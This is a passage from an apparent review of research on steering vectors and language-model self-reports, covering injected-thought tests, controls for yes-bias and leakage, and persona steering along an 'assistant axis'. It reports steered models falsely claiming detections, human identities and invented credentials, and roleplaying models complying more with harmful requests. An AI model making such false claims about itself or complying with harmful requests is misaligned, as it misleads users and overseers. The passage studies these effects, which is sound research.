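To match the impact, the experimenter runs the model with and without each direction and compares its predictions for the next token:

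D = average over tokens of JS(p₀, p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with the direction, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The experimenter then rescales the random direction until its D matches the steering vector's. In the pain study, the two D values agreed to within about 3%.

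The text-only control and the unsteered reader use the same words but ask about different subjects. In the text-only control, the model sees the altered answer as its own earlier turn and describes itself, while the reader judges the answer as a passage written by someone else. The text-only control matches the steered model's question exactly, and it serves the internality criterion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. But chat models tend to deny having feelings, so a text-only model may not report an emotion that is plain in the text. This tendency doesn't affect the reader, which isn't describing itself, and in the pain study the reader recognized emotions far more often. A self-report that beats only the text-only control may therefore still contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the text.

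Asking a steered model about someone else is a valid control only if the two questions differ in nothing but their subject. A difference in length misled Lederman and Mahowald at first. "Another assistant" is a better comparison than "a stone", because the trait has to be equally plausible for both subjects. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) applies a similar control to activations. It finds that the words models use while examining themselves correspond to their activations at the time, but that the same words in other contexts do not.

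A control question has to leave the model about as unsure as the real question does, because an absurd one can fail to reveal a yes-bias that appears only when the model is in doubt. Lederman and Mahowald asked two models 20 questions whose answer was "no", using ten concepts, 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 steered trials per question. In Qwen, "yes" became more common for only one of the questions it had answered "no" without steering: "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. That question is about the model itself, and its answer is less obviously "no" than the answer to a question about the moon. *Latent Introspection* found that injection shifted responses by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that the model often got wrong. The largest shift on questions about introspection was 39.1 points,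 but under several conditions responses to those difficult factual questions shifted more than responses to the introspection questions.

The last two controls in the table matter when the model does not report the state. If a linear probe can't find the state in the activations, the lack of a report is little evidence about whether the model can access it. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in a simple form, although the model might not use it. The trained reporter must be tested on text that is identical in every condition, as in the pain study, so that it can't learn the answer from the wording. Its success shows that the questions and scoring can register a true report, but not that the untrained model has any way to report the state.

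### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter asks a model, with and without steering, whether it agrees with "I am risk-seeking" and whether it agrees with the same statement about another assistant. Each of the four combinations has 200 trials.

| Claim | Sham | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am risk-seeking" | 10% | 60% | +50 points |
| "The other assistant is risk-seeking" | 12% | 55% | +43 points |

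The raw effect of 50 points looks dramatic. But the vector also made the model say the same of another assistant, which it can't have learned by registering its own state. The self-specific effect is what remains after subtracting that:

self-specific effect = (self steered − self sham) − (other steered − other sham)
= (60 − 10) − (55 − 12)
= 50 − 43
= 7 points

To see whether 7 points could be chance, the experimenter adds up the sampling variance of the four percentages. Each contributes p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion of trials with the claim and n is the number of trials:

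variance = (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 200
= 0.6831 / 200
= 0.00342

The standard error is the square root, 0.058, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either way. The interval for the self-specific effect runs from −4 to 18 points, which includes zero. With the same percentages, the experimenter would need about 1,100 trials per cell for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 7-point effect from zero.

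This calculation treats every trial as independent. If the 200 trials consist of 20 questions asked ten times each, the true interval is probably wider, because answers to the same question tend to agree. To account for this, Ferrara calculates intervals by resampling whole benchmark items, which keeps all the trials on an item together.

How the experimenter counts unreadable answers can change the conclusion. Suppose that 20 of the 200 steered answers about the model itself and 6 of the 200 about the other assistant were gibberish, and that every sham answer was readable. The 60% and 55% above count the gibberish answers as trials without a claim. If the experimenter excludes them instead, the rates become 120/180 (66.7%) and 110/194 (56.7%). The self-specific effect then rises to 12.0 points, with an interval of ±11.6 that just excludes zero, even though the model's claims are the same.

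Even a clearly positive self-specific effect would not be enough to show that steering made the model claim something false about itself. Subtracting the answers about the other assistant removes leakage and yes-bias to the extent that they affect both questions equally. It would not remove the effect of a change of character, because a model playing a daredevil has no reason to call other assistants daredevils. The experimenter would also still need the measurement of conduct to tell whether the claim was false.

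### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

Ferrara's framework, published in August 2026, combines most of these controls in one test of whether models can report changes to their own computation. Ferrara starts with an ordinary benchmark question, such as a maths problem, and alters one part of the model's processing. He then asks the model whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of thing the change affected. He also repeats the question in a sham run, a run with a random direction and a text-only run. The tests covered eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks.

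The main score compares how often the model reports a change on altered runs, H, with how often it does so on sham runs, F:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and d′ is zero when the two rates are equal. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

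None of the eight models did better than the sham control. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 matched pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where d′ was 0.004 and AUROC was 0.5007. An equivalence test, which estimates how large an effect could still be consistent with the data, puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. The other six models had far fewer pairs, so their individual results are less certain.

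Raw answers are hard to interpret without sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on every readable run, altered or sham. In the eight-model comparison, Mistral-7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered runs but also on 89.5% of sham runs, so the first figure is weak evidence of detection. Its reports of change on sham runs are false claims about itself that no intervention caused. In seven of the eight models, a random direction produced more reports of change than the real intervention did. Phi-4, for example, reported a change on 58.0% of runs with a random direction and 29.5% with the intervention.

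That last comparison is weaker than planned. Ferrara closely matched the random direction's effect on the output to the intervention's only for Qwen2.5-7B, where the two divergences were 0.231 and 0.234. For Mistral-7B, the random direction disturbed the output about 40% more than the intervention did, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the direction's length. The text-only control was also the weakest of three planned versions, but this matters little because no model beat even the sham.

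Two further checks make it unlikely that the test was too insensitive. A linear probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors on 48 held-out examples when applied to later layers. Ferrara also used 400 random directions to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one type of change. The trained copy answered correctly on all 100 new directions and all 100 sham runs.

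Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on sham runs, a difference that a probe recording only "yes" or "no" would miss. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it, but its interval, 0.577 to 0.719, is well above 0.5.

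The problem with unreadable answers also occurs in Ferrara's data. In a second set of runs on three models, 11.1% of sham answers and 14.4% of altered answers were unreadable. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers in the large comparison as reports of no change instead of dropping them, d′ fell from +0.004 to −0.122. The negative value comes from the extra unreadable answers on altered runs, and neither value supports a claim of detection.

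The finding seems to conflict with that of Zou and colleagues, whose models could often locate an injected concept. But Zou and colleagues chose settings that worked well and asked which of ten words was affected, while most of Ferrara's runs used a single layer and a general question about change. Ferrara's second set of runs covered six layers, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features and also found no detection, but those interventions mostly removed or weakened parts of the computation, which left the model with no concept to name. Ferrara's result is strong evidence that these models can't report whether an arbitrary change has occurred. It doesn't test whether a vector for risk-taking would make them describe themselves as risk-seeking, but it suggests that any such claim would be unlikely to come from detecting the vector.

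### How a question can change the state

All of these tests assume that asking about a state leaves it mostly unchanged. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The original continued without the question, so no rating could influence a later one.

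They used linear probes to track wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To isolate the effect of the question, they compared two readings taken at the first token of the model's next message. One followed the rating question and the other followed the user's real next message:

displacement = (average after the question − average after the real message) / standard deviation after the real message

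The median displacement was 3.1 standard deviations in either direction. A question that doesn't mention feelings, about the length of the model's last response, had the same median effect. On average, each of six questions shifted the readings towards less happiness, interest and focus and more impulsivity.

The ratings mostly followed the model's state after the question had shifted it. A rise of one standard deviation in the linear probe's reading before the question went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the trait, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the reading after the question. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response strengthened the link with the earlier state only slightly, by at most 0.05.

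The ratings were also unspecific. The rating followed the linear probe for its own trait more closely than the probes for the other three traits in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and trait. The models' ratings of themselves correlated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". For focus, the correlation with ratings of the user was stronger.

Adding the vector for a trait moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, which shows that the ratings carry some information. But in the two models where Martorell and Bianchi also tried 20 random directions of the same length, the trait vector had a larger effect than all of them in only four of eight cases. In LLaMA 1B, the vector for focus moved the focus rating by −0.03 points, while one random direction moved it by almost 4. The vector for wellbeing moved its rating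 by 5.17 points in the same model, so testing only wellbeing would have made self-ratings look much more reliable.

The displacement may be partly due to the answer format. All six questions told the model to reply only with a number, so the readings may reflect the switch from conversation to a one-digit answer as much as the act of asking. The linear probe may also pick up the rating itself, which the model is computing at that token. Neither possibility would make the rating a good measure of the earlier state, but other kinds of question might disturb that state less.

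In a steering experiment, the sham run must contain exactly the same question, so that the average shift the question causes cancels out. The sham run can't correct for a question that changes how the vector acts, but reading the activations just before and just after the question would help reveal such a change. A neutral question in the same format, such as one about the length of the last response, shows how far steering moves any number the model gives. If a "risk-seeking" vector raises the model's ratings of both its appetite for risk and the length of its last answer by two points, the experiment shows how steering affects the model's use of numbers but provides no evidence about its view of itself.

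## Whether steering makes a model agree to any claim about itself

A vector that raises every number a model gives could just as easily make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Researchers have studied this mostly by asking the model whether it can tell that someone has altered its activations. This question is useful because the experimenter always knows the right answer.

### The injected-thought test

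In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tells a model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. To make the vector for "bread", he records the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for prompts about other words. He adds this vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the answer.

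A trial counts as a success if the model answers coherently, claims to detect an injection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model first uses the word and then explains it. In one such case, the model denied any injection, began to describe its "typical amphitheaters", and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials.

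Stronger steering produced another kind of false claim. When steered with a "vegetables" vector, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and with a "dust" vector it reported a faint speck of dust. These claims look like leakage, and Lindsey counts them as failures.

To check for yes-bias, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. Random vectors had less effect on detection than concept vectors. He had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in his main test, and even then the model claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

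The wording of the question mattered a good deal, though. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with an injection. Only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### False claims in larger open models

Lederman and Mahowald ran the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model claimed a detection without steering, but with only 30 unsteered trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.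 The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, which are common under strong steering.

When Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen at layer 30 and strength 6, using the framing of the real test, it made false claims about hands in 29% of trials and about Donald Trump and the cow in 16%. Without steering, Qwen never agreed to the claim about the cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either false claim, at a rate of 53.9% for that layer averaged over strengths.

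The framing seems to matter a lot. When asked directly whether it had a physical form, Qwen answered yes in only 0.4% of steered trials. Part of the gap between this figure and the 29% may come from averaging. The 0.4% covers every layer and strength tested, many of which also have little effect on detection, while the 29% comes from a single setting at which steering works well.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model distinguishes between the claims, because it agrees more readily to something an experimenter can really do than to having hands. But the same ordering would appear if steering weakened the model's usual "no" and its answers then depended on how plausible each claim sounded. Two of their control questions provide weak evidence for this explanation, because they suggest that steering can weaken a "yes" as well as a "no". Without steering, Qwen wrongly answered "yes" when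 asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy a diamond. Under steering, it answered "yes" to each only about half the time. The evidence is weak because they asked each question only once without steering.

They also have evidence against a general push towards "yes". The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In trials where the steered models denied any injection, steering often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On the plain control questions, steering mostly lowered this ratio. The comparison doesn't cover the question about hands, where the correct answer was less clear.

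In a further control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a transcript of another model taking the test and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no clue, yet at many layers the steered model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, so its claims of detection at those layers are not evidence of self-knowledge. Their later experiments used only settings where the two rates clearly differed, mostly layers 20 to 35. Given the effect of prompt length, though, some of these layers may have passed only because the transcript was long.

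### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

If a model could read the content of an injected thought, most of its guesses should be right or nearly right. The judge model accepted related words, such as "snow" for "cold", but Qwen still rarely succeeded. Qwen's usual wrong guess, "apple", is also the word it gives with 97% probability when told to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, although Llama almost never gives that word when told to name one. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

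Correct guesses also came later in Qwen's answers, after about 15 words with steering at layer 20 and 43 words with steering at layer 35, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses. The first word of the answer often determined whether the model claimed a detection. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the injected word, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without steering, this replacement never led the model to claim a detection.

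Detection still works when the steering stops before the answer, so the model seems to detect a change while reading the question. The name it then gives often comes from steering that leaks into the answer. But for layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering before the answer made no significant difference to naming, so leakage from continued steering can't explain every correct name.

Models that also process images show a similar gap. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and reported none when there was no injection. It named the concept in 3.3% of trials, but produced it in 8.7% when the researchers steered it and asked only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it in the image, in 34.7% of trials. Gemma also named concepts more often when asked about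 its thoughts than under steering alone. Injections never changed its correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions.

These results matter for traits because a model could be good at detecting that something has changed and still have no basis for a specific claim such as "I am risk-seeking".

### When "yes" carries no information

In Llama-3.1-8B, a general bias toward "yes" accounts for the whole effect, because "yes" rose just as much on factual questions as on the question about an injected thought. In an appendix, Hahami and colleagues take this match as confirmation that the model was sensitive to the injection. They draw the opposite conclusion in the main text, which is right, because real sensitivity would have raised "yes" more on the injected-thought question than on the factual ones.

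*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group, breaks the effect down by layer. It counts a detection whenever "yes" gains on "no" compared with its unsteered level. By this measure, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at layer 0. But "yes" gained nearly the same amount on the detection question (3.19 logits) as on the factual ones (3.22). Without steering, "yes" trailed "no" by 3.96 logits, so the model would usually say "no" even after this gain. If those were the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" would rise from about 2% to about 32%.

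Injections at layer 8 and above made "yes" slightly less likely on average, again by the same amount for both kinds of question. An experimenter who steers at those layers might see fewer false claims and wrongly conclude that the model's judgement has improved.

The same small model did far better on questions that didn't ask for a yes-or-no answer. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, it was right up to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could do neither task when the injection came after about layer 10. The model therefore has usable information about an injection, even though its "yes" answers are uninformative. But neither task let it answer that nothing had been injected,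 so neither shows whether it would report an injection that wasn't there.

Hahami and colleagues then trained Llama models to find the altered sentence, using examples with many concepts and several injection layers. Averaged over layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the 1B model, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 3B model and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8B model. The 1B model reached only 14.9% when they trained it with random noise instead of concept vectors, so the 1B model trained on concept vectors had probably not learned to detect just any disturbance.

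They also report that the training carried over to comparing strengths, which the models had not practised. The 1B model's average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was still roughly at chance on average after training, although it reached 100% at its best setting.

The training could not have corrected a bias towards answering yes, because every example contained an injection and the prepared answer opened with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The model filled in only the sentence number (and, in one version, the concept), and was never trained to answer that nothing had been injected. A model trained this way might locate real injections well and still report an injection when there was none.

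### Unusual prompts and injected thoughts

A model can pass the checks for yes-bias and still be wrong about what has happened to it. Singh and colleagues point out that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's test. They separate the two claims by telling a model in its prompt that it is obsessed with a topic, which makes its state unusual without any injection.

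Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials but falsely reported them on the "obsessed" trials, which involved no steering. A yes-bias caused by steering can't explain these false reports, but a general sensitivity to anything unusual can. Offering only "injection" or "nothing" is a little unfair, because a model that noticed the strange prompt had no accurate option. But adding a third choice for manipulated text didn't solve the problem. Llama chose "injection" too often, Qwen3-32B tended to choose "nothing", and Gemma-3-27B, which had done fairly well with two choices, couldn't distinguish the conditions either.

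Singh and colleagues found a related problem in experiments that ask a model to predict labels computed from its own activations. A simple classifier, given only the numerical codes for the input words before the model had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. When they shuffled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. Accurate predictions can therefore come from the text of the question, without the model reading its own state.

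### How an injection overcomes "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers the strongest reply to the objection that steering just biases a model towards saying yes, because it traces the steps between the injection of a concept and the model's answer. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62.

The base model, which had not yet had chat training, claimed a detection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been an injection. The chat model detected about 39% of injections at their usual strength and made no false claims. To find the stage of training responsible, the researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy after each stage. The change came with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Training on the favoured answers alone did not produce the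 change, and neither did preference training with shuffled pairs.

The researchers next tested whether the detected vectors simply pushed the model towards agreement. If a single direction for agreeing explained all the detections, reversing a vector that pushed the model towards "yes" would push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered along the difference between their vectors, in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to claim a detection.

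Another test split each concept vector into two parts: the component along the average difference between detected and undetected concepts, and the remainder. Replacing the first part with that of an undetected concept cut the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing the second cut it to 44.4%. A single direction therefore explains part of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained.

They used transcoders to find the circuit. These are separately trained networks that imitate part of a layer using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features that the paper calls evidence carriers respond to it, each to particular directions and more strongly as the dose rises. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others respond to general patterns such as interjections. Together they suppress a much smaller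 set of "gate" features in later layers, which are most active when there is no injection and push the answer towards "no". Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report a detection.

The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they reset the most influential gates to their unsteered values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' steered values into an unsteered run, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time, although nobody had injected a concept. Resetting 200 features that push towards "yes" made no meaningful difference. An injection therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the model's tendency to answer "no".

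This rules out a simple push towards "yes", but a subtler bias would be consistent with the same circuit. Many of the gates respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions of all kinds. If an injection makes the model less likely to answer "no" in general, the model might also agree more often to other doubtful claims, such as having hands. Resetting the gates while asking a steered Gemma whether it has hands would test this directly. If the reset removed any false claims along with the detections, both would share a cause.

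The attention heads that Zou and colleagues identified have a similar division of roles, and the evidence for this doesn't rely on a transcoder's approximation. Restoring the middle-layer heads to their unsteered outputs suppressed reports of a change, even when the later heads still supplied its location.

Chat training may also stop the model from reporting injections that it can detect. At a lower strength, removing the direction behind Gemma's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers then trained a single vector, added on every run, to make the model answer "yes" when a concept had been injected and "no" when none had. It raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points and caused no false alarms. The contrast with the training used by Hahami and colleagues suggests that training for accurate self-reports should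 include examples with nothing to report.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model can also answer "no" when its internal activations show signs of steering. In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked about that exchange, so the model could rely only on stored activations. The probability of "yes" barely changed, from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one, but the logit lens showed a signal of the injection from about layer 48 of 64. The signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

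Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but to only 0.8% without one. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document reduced accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. An experimenter who tried only one prompt could reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

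The researchers also tested whether Qwen could identify the injected concept, by giving it a numbered list of nine concepts and reading its choice at layer 62. With the most favourable prompt, that layer gave the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Qwen thus retained more information about the injected concept than Lederman and Mahowald's "apple" guesses would suggest. Both papers acknowledge, though, that the injected representation may have persisted until the model read the list, without the model recognizing it as an injected thought.

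In other prompts, the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. Its answers distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one about as well as when the researchers had described the injection correctly. Whenever it said yes, it was responding to a real change but wrongly attributing it to fine-tuning.

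### From "something changed" to "I take risks"

The same could easily happen with traits. Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards formal language and asks whether it has become more reckless. If the model detects a change, and recklessness is the only explanation given in the question, it may say yes. Its claim would be false even though the change it detected was real. A model that scores well on the injected-thought test could still make this error, and might even be more likely to make it.

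An answer can also be evidence of steering without being a report on it. Unsteered Qwen always said no to the question about the cow, so a "yes" would be a good sign that someone had steered it. But an observer could infer this only by knowing how Qwen normally responds. For the same reason, if a model calls itself risk-seeking only when steered, that alone does not show that it knows its attitude to risk.

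Experimenters could test for this by steering a model towards risk-taking and asking, in separate sessions, whether its attitude to risk, its patience or its honesty has changed. The vector should not affect patience or honesty, and the unsteered model should assign similar probabilities to all three changes. If steering makes "yes" more likely by the same amount for each trait, the model is at most reporting that something is different. If "yes" becomes more likely mainly for risk, the content of the vector has affected the answer, though leakage could cause this as easily as state tracking. If the model answers "no" to all three questions, its middle layers may still represent the change, so experimenters should check them before concluding that the model had nothing to report.

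## Steering who the model says it is and what it says it wrote

A model that reports an injected thought is making a claim about one moment of its processing. Steering can also change what a model says about more lasting facts, such as whether it is a person or whether it wrote a particular text. These claims are easier to check, since we know, for example, that Qwen is a language model from Alibaba and has no birthplace. Interpreting a false answer is harder, because a chat model may also say false things about itself when asked to play a part.

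### The Assistant Axis

Golden Gate Claude came from amplifying a single concept. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the direction that separates a model's usual character from the other characters it can play. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The team drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. That made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated how fully each answer took on the role, and the team averaged the activations over the answers that qualified. They also collected 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

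axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over all fully played roles

Subtracting this vector steers the model away from its usual character. The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant is almost at the end with the reviewers and consultants.

To test what steering does to identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near that end, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accept such a role but still call themselves an AI. The team gave each model four prompts per role and asked who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. A judge model then classified who seemed to be speaking.

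All three models took on other identities more often when steered away from the assistant. Lu and colleagues chart the rates without giving percentages, but they describe how the models differed. Llama was the most likely to drop the assistant identity, and it took on human and nonhuman identities equally often. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and mostly took on nonhuman characters. Qwen claimed to be human most often. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen named Alibaba's laboratory without steering, but said it was born in São Paulo when steered. As a nutritionist, steered Qwen called itself Dr. Elara Quinn and claimed board certification and more than a decade of experience. In its summary of the study, Anthropic also reports that "some models" invented backstories and claimed years of professional experience.

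Stronger steering often produced a theatrical, mystical voice instead. For example, Llama, as a planner, wrote of pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos, then gave its name as Ka'zion.

### Mistaken, or in character?

Qwen's statement "I was born in São Paulo" is false when judged against fixed facts. But the prompt had told Qwen that it was an economist, and a model that plays an assigned role may still be able to identify itself correctly. Llama often role-played without any steering, and it could evidently invent a person in one answer and still describe the role-play correctly in another. As a planner, it said its name was Ethan Thompson, and as an economist, it said that it was role-playing when asked.

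Steering sometimes removed the correct description as well. When Llama was playing an engineer and the team asked whether it was a large language model, it said yes without steering and no with it. This is the clearest false claim in the study because the team asked about the fact directly. But a human engineer would also say no, as would an actor who refused to break character. The answers about role-playing are less clear. Steered Gemma replied "Perhaps", and steered Llama insisted that it was an economist but added that it would "don the cloak" of one.

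The prompt supplied the profession in these answers, the model made up the rest, and the vector seems to have weakened its tendency to add that it is an AI. Yes-bias explains these answers poorly because it can't supply a name and would have pushed Llama's answer about being a language model the other way. Simple leakage is also unlikely, because an average over hundreds of roles contains nothing specific about São Paulo or nutrition.

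A separate experiment without steering supports the view that the axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, while the role determines which character it has become. Lu and colleagues put models into different roles and then made harmful requests. The further a model's activations lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from that end, and models complied more in the demon role.

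These results suggest a change of character, but they don't show whether the model is mistaken about itself, because every prompt in the identity test gave it a reason to play a role. A better test would steer the model without assigning a role, ask the same five questions, and then ask it to drop any role it might be playing. If it still claimed to come from São Paulo, role-play would be a less convincing explanation.

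The closest evidence comes from long conversations in which the models had no assigned role and no one steered them. As a simulated user grew more attached and distressed, Llama moved away from the assistant end and said that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". The team then replayed the user's messages with activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far along the axis:

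h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis v, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula moves the model up to τ if it is below and otherwise changes nothing. With capping, Llama suggested that the user also seek out other people, and it recognized signs of serious distress that it had missed before. So the axis affects how a model presents itself even when nobody has asked it to play a role. However, these were a few selected conversations, and Llama never claimed to be human in them.

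### Steering towards a famous person

Steering along the axis moves a model away from its usual identity without specifying a new one. A vector for a particular person allows a more demanding test. If steering made a model identify as Marie Curie, the model should presumably draw on its information about her life.

In tests by Bas and Novak, a judge model scored Llama 3.1 8B's portrayals of public figures such as Curie, Alan Turing and Albert Einstein at 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting. The gap was smaller for general character types such as pirates and vegan advocates, which scored 67.1 with steering and 88.7 with prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change the style of an answer but can't supply the substance of an identity. On this view, a Curie vector changes how the model talks without adding facts about her life.

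Bas and Novak's measurements don't fully support their conclusion. The judge gave a single score for the whole portrayal, and the study didn't test knowledge separately, so an answer could score badly because it lacked facts, used the wrong voice or was incoherent. Incoherence is a real possibility, because answers for public figures deteriorated early as the dose rose, and the average relevance score across all behaviours was 44.0 with steering, compared with about 80 with prompting. They also steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better.

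If they are right, that is evidence against the idea that steering gives a model a new, coherent belief about who it is. It would also help explain why Qwen's invented people, such as Dr. Elara Quinn, seem so complete, since they have no real biographies for the model to get wrong.

To test whether steering a model towards Marie Curie changes more than the name it gives, an experimenter could ask it where it was born and, separately, where Marie Curie was born. If the model said that it was Curie and that Curie was born in Warsaw, but gave another birthplace for itself, the steering would have changed its name without connecting it to the facts it can recall about her. If neither answer was Warsaw, the steering vector might only have damaged its recall.

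### "As a language model"

Lu and colleagues' axis combines everything that distinguishes the assistant from hundreds of other characters. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) isolates one part of it, the habit of saying things like "I'm just an AI" or "I don't have feelings". Maczan calls this the disclaimer voice and contrasts it with an experiential voice, which includes claims such as "I feel" and "I wonder".

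Maczan first found that the form of the prompt affects how often models give disclaimers and make experiential claims. Chat models normally receive a conversation inside a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Maczan asked eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters ten questions about themselves, ten times each, with and without the template. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer and 1% an experiential claim, compared with 36% and 15% without it. The weights and questions were the same, so a comparison between a steered model and a sham needs to use the same template for both.

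In three of the models, Maczan computed a disclaimer direction by subtracting the average activation without a disclaimer from the average with one. He then added or subtracted it at a middle layer while the model wrote its answer. As a control, he used a random direction of the same length. The table shows how many answers contained a disclaimer when the template was in place.

| Model | Unsteered | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction |
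|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% | About 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% | Little change |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% | Little change |

The control failed in Qwen. A random direction reduced disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the real one reduced them by only 10. Maczan says the real direction changed Qwen's disclaimers more than the random one did, but this is true only when the real direction is added. He also argues that Qwen can't simply be sensitive to any large vector, since the two directions were equally long. Equal length doesn't rule this out, because if Qwen were sensitive to any large vector, a random one of the same length would be expected to change its answers.

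For Qwen, then, the drop after subtraction is not evidence that Maczan found and removed something specific to disclaimers. The drop from 40% to 30% could be chance. If each condition had 100 answers, as in the comparison of templates, the 95% interval for the drop would extend about 13 points either way, which includes zero. General disruption could also lower the count, because a garbled answer is unlikely to contain a clear disclaimer. At three times the dose in the table, all the output was broken and the disclaimers disappeared.

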